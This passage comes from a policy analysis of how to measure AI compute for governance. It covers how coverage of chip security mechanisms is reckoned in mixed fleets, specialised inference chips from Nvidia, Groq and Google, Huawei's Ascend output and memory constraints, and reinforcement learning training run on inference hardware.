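A coverage share for a mixed fleet is therefore ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the workload. Suppose a mechanism governs the 100 H100s in the small fleet but none of the H20s. On their own, the H100s could produce 45% of the fleet's output and the H20s 20%. The other 35% requires both kinds of chip working together. An official could report coverage as 45%, the share the governed chips could produce alone, or as 80%, the share the owner would lose without them.

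By the same arithmetic, some smuggled chips are undervalued by their scores. If a company with 1,000 H20s obtains 100 H100s, each H100 adds almost as much output as three H100s would produce without the H20s. These figures leave out transfer delays and assume perfect scheduling, so a real operator would gain somewhat less.

### The specialised chips compared with an H100

The next table gives each chip's weight in H100s. In the arithmetic column, a 4-bit operation counts as half an 8-bit one, as in the US export score.

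| Chip | Status | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin CPX, 2025 design | Never sold | 3.8 | About 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Rubin CPX, reported redesign | Expected in 2027 | Up to 12.6 | Not reported | 2.1 |
| Groq 3 LPU | In production | 0.62 | 45 | 0.006 |
| Google TPU 8t | Listed as "coming soon" | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Google TPU 8i | Listed as "coming soon" | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

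### Rubin CPX: a prefill chip not yet on sale

In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, which it expected to be available at the end of 2026. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, called it a game changer, arguing that disaggregated serving could reach its full potential only with hardware specialised for each phase.

The design paired fast arithmetic with 128 GB of GDDR7. Nvidia advertised 30 petaflop/s at 4 bits. *Rubin CPX*, a technical reference page, treats that figure as assuming sparsity, so the table uses half. If it was actually for dense arithmetic, the weight doubles to 7.6. The bandwidth entry is an estimate based on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which gets 1.8 TB/s from the same kind of memory.

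On its own, this chip could have served users, but it would have generated an answer for a single user at about half an H100's speed. In a mixed system, it could have done the prefill work of nearly four H100s while chips with faster memory handled the decoding.

*SPAD* (2025) simulates a similar chip for prefill, with about twice the H100's speed at matrix arithmetic, cheaper GDDR7 memory and a 52% lower hardware cost. The simulated chip is slightly slower than an H100 on inputs longer than about 12,000 tokens, where attention starts to strain its weaker memory and slower non-matrix units. Agents often send much longer inputs, though they can reuse most of the cache.

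Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that Nvidia had removed the CPX from its roadmap by March 2026. When journalists asked about it, Nvidia representatives said they were focusing on Groq's chips, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*.

The project seems to have since restarted. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects production of a redesigned CPX in the first quarter of 2027, according to *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site. It would have 168 GB of HBM4 (a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory) and nearly the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin, the chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. The table uses Rubin's rating of 50 petaflop/s for inference. Kuo says Nvidia recommends pairing each Rubin with one CPX, which would send it finished caches over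 Ethernet.

The redesign drops the cheap memory that set the original apart. It costs less than a standard Rubin because it has slower links and less memory than the standard chip's 288 GB. For now, neither version belongs in a count of the world's stock of AI compute.

### The Groq 3 LPU: very fast memory, and very little of it

Groq's latest language processing unit (LPU), like its first chip, holds the model in SRAM. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025 and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) puts the deal at $20 billion, and CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive. On 24 August 2026, Nvidia said the resulting system, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production. Nebius was the first cloud company to adopt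 it.

An LPX rack holds 256 LPUs, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM that it can read at 150 TB/s, according to NVIDIA. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) gives the rack's 8-bit arithmetic speed as 315 petaflop/s. The rack therefore equals 159 H100s by arithmetic speed, about 11,500 by memory bandwidth and 1.6 by memory capacity.

The rack generates text far more slowly than its bandwidth suggests. In a test by Artificial Analysis that NVIDIA describes, the rack generated 3,431 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, given 100,000 tokens of input. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 31 GB, and the rack's SRAM is fast enough to read them 1.2 million times per second. The measured number of tokens per second is less than 0.3% of that. NVIDIA explains that with few users, the time chips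 spend exchanging and combining results can exceed the time saved by dividing the work. One H100 could generate at most about 108 tokens per second with this model at 8 bits and without speculative decoding, so the rack is roughly 32 times as fast for a single user.

Used alone, LPUs suit small and medium models. The current chip supports no number format smaller than 8 bits, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1.6 TB. Storing them would require thirteen racks, or more than 3,300 LPUs, not counting the KV cache. Nvidia plans to add 4-bit arithmetic in 2027, which would halve the number of LPUs needed to store the parameters.

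In a mixed system, Nvidia pairs LPX racks with racks of 72 Rubin chips in three ways:

- **Separate prefill and decode:** the Rubins read the input and send the cache across once per turn, and the LPUs write the whole answer.
- **Separate parts of each layer:** the Rubins hold the cache and do the attention step, which looks up earlier tokens. The LPUs do the feed-forward step, which needs no cache, so their small memory doesn't limit the length of the context. The racks exchange intermediate results for every token.
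- **Drafting:** the LPUs run a small model that proposes tokens, and the Rubins check them with the large model.

LPUs help most when users want fast answers. ServeTheHome reports that adding them raises performance up to fivefold at the highest speeds per user, but total throughput efficiency falls as operators move more work to them. LPUs would therefore get a high weight in a count of capacity for fast agents and a low weight in one for overnight document processing, where Rubins alone do better.

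Counts based on the supply chain may also miss LPUs, because Samsung makes them and they use no high-bandwidth memory. An estimate of AI chip production based on shipments of that memory, or on the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's main chips, would leave LPUs out. The US limit on DRAM bandwidth likewise doesn't cover their SRAM.

### Google's TPU 8t and 8i

In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for pretraining and the TPU 8i for serving. The two chips' specifications differ less than those descriptions suggest. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the 8i has 80% of the 8t's arithmetic speed, 32% more memory bandwidth and a third more memory capacity.

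Google's serving chip, the 8i, counts as about 2.6 H100s whether measured by arithmetic or by bandwidth. Its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is therefore almost exactly the same as that of the H100, which companies have used widely for training. The 8t has more arithmetic per unit of bandwidth than either chip.

The chips' networks differ more. Google links up to 9,600 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid, which suits the steady traffic between neighbouring chips in training. An 8i group has at most 1,024 active chips, but a message between any two takes at most seven steps, compared with sixteen in a three-dimensional grid of that size. Short routes help when a model's specialised sub-networks sit on different chips, because each token may have to travel to several chips.

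Either chip can handle both phases of inference alone. Using the 8t for prefill and the 8i for decode would improve each phase by only a quarter to a third compared with using the other chip, so neither depends on its partner as an LPU does.

In November Google added two more systems. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, so anyone counting chips has to specify whether it counts as one or two. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but with a different host processor and a network like the 8i's. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four systems as "coming soon". The previous generation, Ironwood, was generally available as a single chip for both training and inference.

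Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres, where its billing records could cover their use. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) says that customers can now install them in their own buildings.

### Whether an "inference" label rules out training

If a regulator excluded every chip sold for inference from the training count, the total would depend on how companies market their chips. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that Google sells the 8tx mainly for confidential inference, even though it contains the same silicon as the 8t, Google's pretraining chip. Google Cloud's page calls the 8tx "great for small-scale training".

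The 8i could also train large models. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both the 8t and the 8i support every stage of AI development. If the 8i runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its 4-bit speed, as the 8t does, then a full group of 1,024 chips matches the arithmetic speed of about 2,600 H100s. That is more than DeepSeek used to train V3, which took 2,048 H800s, so the owner of one group could plausibly train a similar model.

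A chip's label is some evidence of its likely use. Google claims that the 8t gives up to 2.7 times as much training performance per dollar as Ironwood, so a buyer who mainly wanted to pretrain models would normally choose it. But a buyer who couldn't get 8t chips, or who already owned a lot of 8i chips, might pretrain on the 8i despite the extra cost.

An inference label on a prefill chip is especially weak evidence that it won't be used for training, because prefill is the phase of inference that most resembles training. According to the reported specifications, the redesigned Rubin CPX would have faster arithmetic and more memory capacity than an H100. Its links within a group of eight chips would run at 1 to 1.5 TB/s, compared with the H100's 0.9 TB/s. None of the reported changes would prevent its owner from training with it.

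The case for leaving the Groq 3 LPU out of a training count is much stronger, because the chip has so little memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide each adjustment. A whole rack, with 128 GB, could hold these for a model of about 8 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 200 racks, or more than 51,000 chips.

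## Huawei's Ascend chips: a domestic supply outside foreign mechanisms

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-selling Chinese-designed AI chips. No mechanism required by US law covers them, so each one adds to the denominator of a coverage share but not to the numerator. How much they lower coverage depends on how the chips are measured. Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to about 530,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, 670,000 by memory bandwidth and 1.1 million by memory capacity.

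### Why US mechanisms stop short of these chips

US law can regulate a chip through the company that designs it, the factory that makes it or the exporter that ships it. Huawei designs its chips in China and increasingly has them made there by SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on chips under US export control, so it would not cover a chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre. Congress cannot order Huawei to add a mechanism, but the Chinese government could, perhaps under an international agreement.

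US controls have widened this separation. As McGuire explains, they bar foreign factories such as TSMC's from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, which forces all production into China. This limits the number of ungoverned chips, because Chinese factories are less advanced and have less capacity, but the chips that are still made come from factories over which the US government has no authority.

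Many Ascends already in use contain foreign-made parts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough to match the computing power of roughly a million H100s. Nobody had required a mechanism in those dies, so they are as ungoverned as the dies SMIC makes.

### The 910 series and the two versions of the 950

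The 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, combines two 910Bs in one package, according to TrendForce (2025). The 950 series followed in 2026. Huawei packages the same 950 die with two kinds of memory, as the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems (which choose posts or products to show people) and as the 950DT for decode and training.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic, in H100s | Bandwidth, in H100s |
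|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 640 trillion | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s (assumed) | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 910C | about 1,600 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.51 | 1.19 |

The 910B's bandwidth is assumed to be half that of the 910C. Published speeds for the 910B vary by about 40% between versions, and the table uses the speed that analysts quote most often.

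The 950 is slower at arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C, with a TPP of 8,000 compared with 12,800. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI gives a compatible explanation, that Huawei shrank each of the two dies in the package from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because manufacturing defects spoil a larger share of big dies.

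The 950PR counts as a prefill chip mainly because the 950DT is much better at decode, not because its own arithmetic is unusually strong. It performs 625 8-bit operations per byte of memory bandwidth, close to the H100's 591. It is roughly half an H100 with extra memory capacity.

It makes sense for Huawei to group training with decode, even though training has more in common with prefill. The two versions have the same arithmetic speed, so a buyer would choose the one with faster memory for training. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR exists because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its chips.

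### What had shipped by late 2026

The 950PR was in volume production by the end of November 2026, but the 950DT was not. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), which cites unnamed analysts, gives a target of about 750,000 units of the 950PR for the year. It forecasts volume supply of the 950DT at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and identifies production capacity, not demand, as the constraint.

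The 950PR that Huawei put on sale is weaker than the one on its roadmap. Tom's Hardware lists the card, the Atlas 350, with 112 GB of memory and 1.56 petaflop/s at 4-bit precision, compared with 128 GB and 2 petaflop/s on the roadmap. If all 750,000 chips match the card, their combined computing power is about 80,000 H100-equivalents lower than the roadmap implies.

The first 950DT cluster began running in mid-November, for customers outside China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost about $150 million, which would buy at most about 7,500 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of around $20,000 each.

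TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans a far larger order of at least 160,000 950DTs, which it would install in Inner Mongolia to serve users. It reportedly has no current plans to train on them. The chips would equal about 81,000 H100s by arithmetic throughput and 191,000 by memory bandwidth.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would improve memory bandwidth more than arithmetic speed. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) says it is due in the first quarter of 2027, with 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.4 times the 950DT's, and twice the 950DT's 8-bit arithmetic speed.

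### Counting the output of 2024 and 2025

Huawei does not publish its chip sales, so *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a dataset from Epoch AI, combines other analysts' unit counts with the range of published chip speeds. Its estimates come from many simulations, each drawing a count and a speed from those ranges. The dataset estimates 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 (90% interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000 to 620,000).

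The same unit counts give a total by memory. Suppose Huawei shipped 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, with the specifications in the table above:

- **by memory bandwidth:** (200,000 × 1.6 + 600,000 × 3.2) ÷ 3.35 ≈ 670,000 H100s
- **by memory capacity:** (200,000 × 64 + 600,000 × 128) ÷ 80 ≈ 1.12 million H100s

The capacity figure is high partly because the H100 has little memory for its speed. Counting in units of a newer Nvidia chip would give Huawei a lower figure.

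Analysts' estimates of the number of chips differ by more than the choice of weight can explain. The next table applies the same method to four counts for 2025, treating all 200,000 of the Commerce Department's chips as 910Cs, the most generous reading.

| Source of the count | 910B | 910C | Arithmetic, in H100s | Bandwidth, in H100s | Capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 | 670,000 | 1.12 million |
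| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 | 700,000 | 1.17 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 | 500,000 | 840,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 0 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 190,000 | 320,000 |

The count from Bernstein, an investment research firm, implies a total below You and colleagues' 90% interval. They preferred SemiAnalysis's count because it was much more detailed, so the interval does not reflect the full spread of opinion. They suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. The estimates are harder to reconcile because McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a 2025 figure of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, limited by a memory shortage.

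All these totals use peak speed. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. If each 910C is counted as 60% of an H100, the 2025 total falls from 530,000 to about 430,000.

### High-bandwidth memory as the limit on production

Chinese companies prepared for the US control on HBM of December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before the deadline, and works out how many chips Huawei could still build from them in 2026:

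1. If Huawei got 80% of the stacks, it had about 166 million GB.
2. It had since built about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. One package in five fails, so these used up 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 44 million GB or so, with the same failure rate, was enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates how much memory was smuggled into China from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly sold it there. It calls the estimate highly speculative. The smuggled memory would raise the number of 910Cs in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

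Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would leave smuggling and Chinese manufacturers as the sources of HBM. According to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses, CXMT, the largest of these manufacturers, will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the company has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200. Mass production could follow in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*).

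Adding the sources together, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Number | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling |
| 950DT (96 GB) | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer |
| 950DT (96 GB) | 80,000 | Smuggling |

Epoch AI estimates this output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. Based on the specifications above, the chips have the combined bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s and the combined capacity of about 2.3 million.

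The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic for this year. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Together with the late arrival of the 950DT, this suggests that much of the estimated supply will slip into 2027.

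### How a shortage affects each version of the 950

Huawei calls the memory in both versions HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because the memory sits too far from the processor in a purported photograph and has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's. It thinks the chip uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. If so, an HBM shortage would limit the supply of the version for decode and training but hardly affect the supply of prefill chips.

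Counting chips by arithmetic speed alone misses much of the difference between the 950PR and the 950DT. Huawei can package 100,000 pairs of 950 dies as either chip, and either way they equal 51,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. In memory bandwidth, they equal 48,000 H100s as 950PRs and 119,000 as 950DTs. If none of the 320,000 950DTs in Huawei's 2026 output shipped on time, that output would fall by 18% in arithmetic speed and 33% in memory bandwidth.

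Serving a model is slower without HBM. A 950PR running Llama 3 8B for one user could generate at most 100 tokens per second, compared with 250 for a 950DT. An operator can use 950PRs for prefill but still needs other chips to generate answers quickly.

For training, the main drawback is lower memory capacity. Huawei lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT with the same 4 TB/s memory bandwidth as the 144 GB version. Epoch AI thinks the smaller version uses stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve, which better matches what CXMT can make. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the 96 GB chips can hold the training state for a model only two-thirds as large as the same number of 144 GB chips could. The training version that Huawei can build now therefore has less memory than the prefill version.

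### What Huawei's output does to coverage

Suppose that every Nvidia chip made in 2026 carried a working mechanism, and that Huawei's chips were the only others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s in arithmetic throughput. Its other figures imply about 20 million H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth. At 288 GB per chip, the total by memory capacity is 21 million.

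| Measure | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 80% |
| Arithmetic, in H100s | 0.88 million | 23 million | 96% |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1.15 million | 20 million | 95% |
| Memory capacity, in H100s | 2.3 million | 21 million | 90% |

Measuring compute by bandwidth instead of arithmetic lowers coverage by less than two percentage points, because Huawei's share is small. The drop would be larger if we counted only chips available to Chinese developers, since Huawei supplies a far larger share of those.

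The choice of measure will matter more if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's by arithmetic and 3.2% by bandwidth. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable memory and pair each gigabyte with 9 times as much arithmetic but only 2.9 times as much bandwidth. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's arithmetic.

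### The Horinger data centre

A national total is a poor guide to how many chips a developer can use for one training run. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides the best evidence on that, using satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses measurements of each building's cooling units to calculate how much heat they could remove, and takes this as a guide to the power the computers could use. It leaves out one zone that had too little cooling for AI chips. The other two zones held four finished buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred cooling fans and what looked like water vapour showed that three of the four were running. The estimate for those three is 170 megawatts, after allowing for a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in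 the area.

The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the mix Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The interval for Horinger alone gives a range of 3% to 12%. The figure is just under 10% by memory bandwidth, if Colossus 2 uses Nvidia chips of the B200 and B300 generation.

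Horinger held about 11% of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye searched for other large sites in China and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China's Ascends are therefore spread across many sites. This dispersion matters much more for pretraining, which needs fast links between chips, than for serving. Colossus 2, a single site, has more than twice the computing power of Huawei's entire 2025 output.

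The site is still large enough for serious training, with about forty times the computing power of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. A regulator would be wrong to exclude it from a training denominator for having far less computing power than Colossus 2.

The site's next expansion could increase its bandwidth proportionally more than its arithmetic. Epoch AI expects a new building in early 2028 with about 76,000 950DTs. These chips would add the arithmetic of 38,000 H100s, less than half of what the site has now, and the bandwidth of 91,000 H100s, almost as much as it has now.

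### How far behind Huawei is

McGuire argues that Huawei is far behind Nvidia and losing ground. In December 2025 he wrote that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the two companies' roadmaps implied a gap of seventeen times by late 2027. He also tested whether Huawei could make up for weak chips by making more of them. He found that even if it made 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

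McGuire considered those numbers very aggressive, but You and colleagues' central estimate for 2025 is also about 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds at the higher count. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that Huawei is producing roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year.

The opposing view is that buyers use whole systems rather than single chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips to work as one group, while Nvidia's rack links 72. SemiAnalysis argues that having five times as many chips more than makes up for each having a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip. The advantage is larger in memory. By their specifications, a CloudMatrix has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 2.4 times the memory capacity of a GB300 rack. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, described such systems as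 the only way to overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking (Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026)).

Both sides can be right, because linking chips makes each one more useful but doesn't increase their number. McGuire calculates that even on his aggressive numbers, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. Linking does affect how much each chip should count. In Epoch's index of serving capacity, larger groups roughly doubled the value of the same Nvidia chips, so a count by peak speed may undervalue Ascends in large groups.

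Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due to link 8,192 chips. Its advertised link speed is equivalent to about 1 TB/s in each direction per chip, slightly more than in Nvidia's current racks. Epoch AI points out that this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and that messages to distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not yet published the figures outsiders need to judge the whole system. The design should suit models with many specialised sub-networks, since spreading these over more chips produces mostly very small messages.

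The case for Huawei also rests on electricity. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid expansion of power generation could help narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more tolerable. McGuire agrees that China matches or surpasses the United States in electricity, but he thinks it lacks chips.

DeepSeek's plans support McGuire on this point. Its site in Inner Mongolia is meant to be gigawatt-scale, but TechNode reports that the installation schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would run about 660,000 Ascends, or 44% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

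Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000, twice as much as a 950DT. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly runs models for users gives up much less by buying Ascends than one that mainly trains models.

Ascend chips are less suited to training than to serving, partly because of their software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. The analysts cited by CFi.CN are more hopeful about the 950DT. They say several developers, whom they do not name, have confirmed that it can support training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, the largest known buyer, plans to use the chip only for inference.

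## Reinforcement learning: when training runs on inference hardware

DeepSeek plans to use its Ascend 950DTs only for inference, but running a model is now a large part of training one. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary model output, and producing them usually takes most of the computing time. A chip that is poor at pretraining can therefore do much of the computation in this later stage of training.

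### One step of a run

RL starts from a pretrained model and repeats the same four stages many times. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run by the startup Prime Intellect that shows the scale of one round:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 256 maths and programming problems, or 4,096 rollouts. This is mostly decode, so memory is usually the limit.
2. A program grades the answers by comparing them with known solutions or running the code against tests. Ordinary processors can do this, but some tasks need a second language model as judge, which takes up AI chips.
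3. The training cluster adjusts the model's weights. As in pretraining, arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and the chips need fast links.
4. The cluster sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. The limit here is the network.

The adjustment depends on how each answer compares with the others in its group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore kept generating until they had a full batch of problems with mixed results, which adds generation work but no update work.

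Generation takes so long partly because chips run it less efficiently than training. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it (about six per parameter rather than two), but by Somala's figures, chips reach about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed when generating, compared with 30–50% when training. By a rough calculation using 10% and 40%, generation takes up 57% of the chip time if the developer trains on every rollout, and 73% if it discards half of them.

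### How the compute divides

Published runs give similar figures. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's next model, which used 60 servers of eight H200s each for RL, 44 of them to generate rollouts. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In one production run on more than 3,000 chips, five chips generated rollouts for each one that computed updates. The paper also reports timings for a small model learning to fix software on 32 H800s.

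| Run | What the figures measure | Generation | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Compute | 80–82% | 18–20% |
| INTELLECT-3 | Chips | 73% | 27% |
| Alibaba, production run | Chips | 83% | 17% |
| Alibaba, software test | Time | 54% | 23% |

Jaghouar and colleagues put inference for INTELLECT-2 at 4 to 4.5 times the FLOPs of training, but it is unclear what this ratio measures. It more likely reflects the peak speed of the machines involved than the number of operations performed. If the ratio counts operations, the machines must have generated at least a dozen tokens for every token in an update.

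*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, also reports that rollouts take most of the time. Gao and colleagues think the use of time is more mixed in agent tasks. In their software test, starting the simulated computers in which the model worked took 15% of the time. When some of these computers failed, the average step lengthened from 366 to 513 seconds, a delay that faster AI chips would not have shortened.

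In Alibaba's production run, though, generation was the bottleneck. The chips that computed updates were idle for up to 62% of a step while they waited for rollouts.

### H20s as training chips

Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost roughly the same. Together, the H20s had 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of the H800s but 45% of the arithmetic speed. On maths problems that needed few turns and long reasoning, the H20s took 49–79% as long as the H800s to generate rollouts. The H800s were faster on a game with 20 to 100 turns, in which the model has to keep processing a growing history, and took as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

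Training steps were fastest when a mixture of H800s and H20s generated the rollouts. With 32 H800s reserved for updates, the team tested three sets of rollout chips of about equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, or 64 H800s and 24 H20s. Each step took 1.12 to 1.37 times as long with H800s alone as with the mixture, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as long with H20s alone.

In the mixed system, including the chips that computed updates, the H20s supplied 3.6% of the arithmetic speed and 23% of the memory bandwidth. A regulator who counted only arithmetic speed would have ignored them, even though replacing them with eight more H800s would have slowed every step by at least 12%. Alibaba was using H20s for training, although Nvidia had designed them to stay just below export thresholds meant for training chips.

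Compared with newer chips, older chips are also more useful for generating rollouts than for serving agents. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a trainer launches a whole batch at once and can delay individual requests, because how soon the batch finishes matters most. This resembles offline work, in which a GB300 matched about 6 H100s on a large model, compared with 25 on Epoch's agentic workload.

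Two things reduce this advantage. First, rollouts vary in length, and in Alibaba's production run the longest response in a step was five to nine times the average. If the trainer waits for every rollout, a slow chip generating a long response delays the whole run. Second, some shortcuts used in serving are risky in training. *What Broke & Why* points out that the update assumes the rollouts came from the model under training, so a shortcut that changes the model's output probabilities can spoil the update. A chip's score on a serving benchmark may therefore overstate its capacity for rollouts.

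### INTELLECT-2: rollouts from scattered machines

INTELLECT-2 tested how far apart rollout generation and model updates could run. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and let anyone contribute machines to generate rollouts. These machines varied in hardware and were spread around the world. The company ran all updates on a central cluster it trusted.

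Each new set of weights was 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the contributors. To avoid waiting, they kept generating with a version of the model up to two steps old. In smaller tests, training worked as well with versions up to four steps old as with the current one. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the central cluster was rarely idle.

The company also had to guard against contributors cheating, for example by running a smaller model. Each machine attached a compact record of its internal calculations, which a trusted computer could check up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the answer. The check shows whether a contributor ran the right model for those rollouts, but a regulator would not know what else the machine was doing.

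The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a 2.2-point gain is less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues think large gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL. The run is good evidence that scattered machines can supply usable rollouts for training, but weak evidence that they can produce a much better model.

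It also provides limited evidence about cheap hardware. Jaghouar and colleagues say that contributors can use consumer cards, but Nvidia's RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory, so a contributor would need several to hold this model at 16 bits. The fastest contributors had full servers of H100s.

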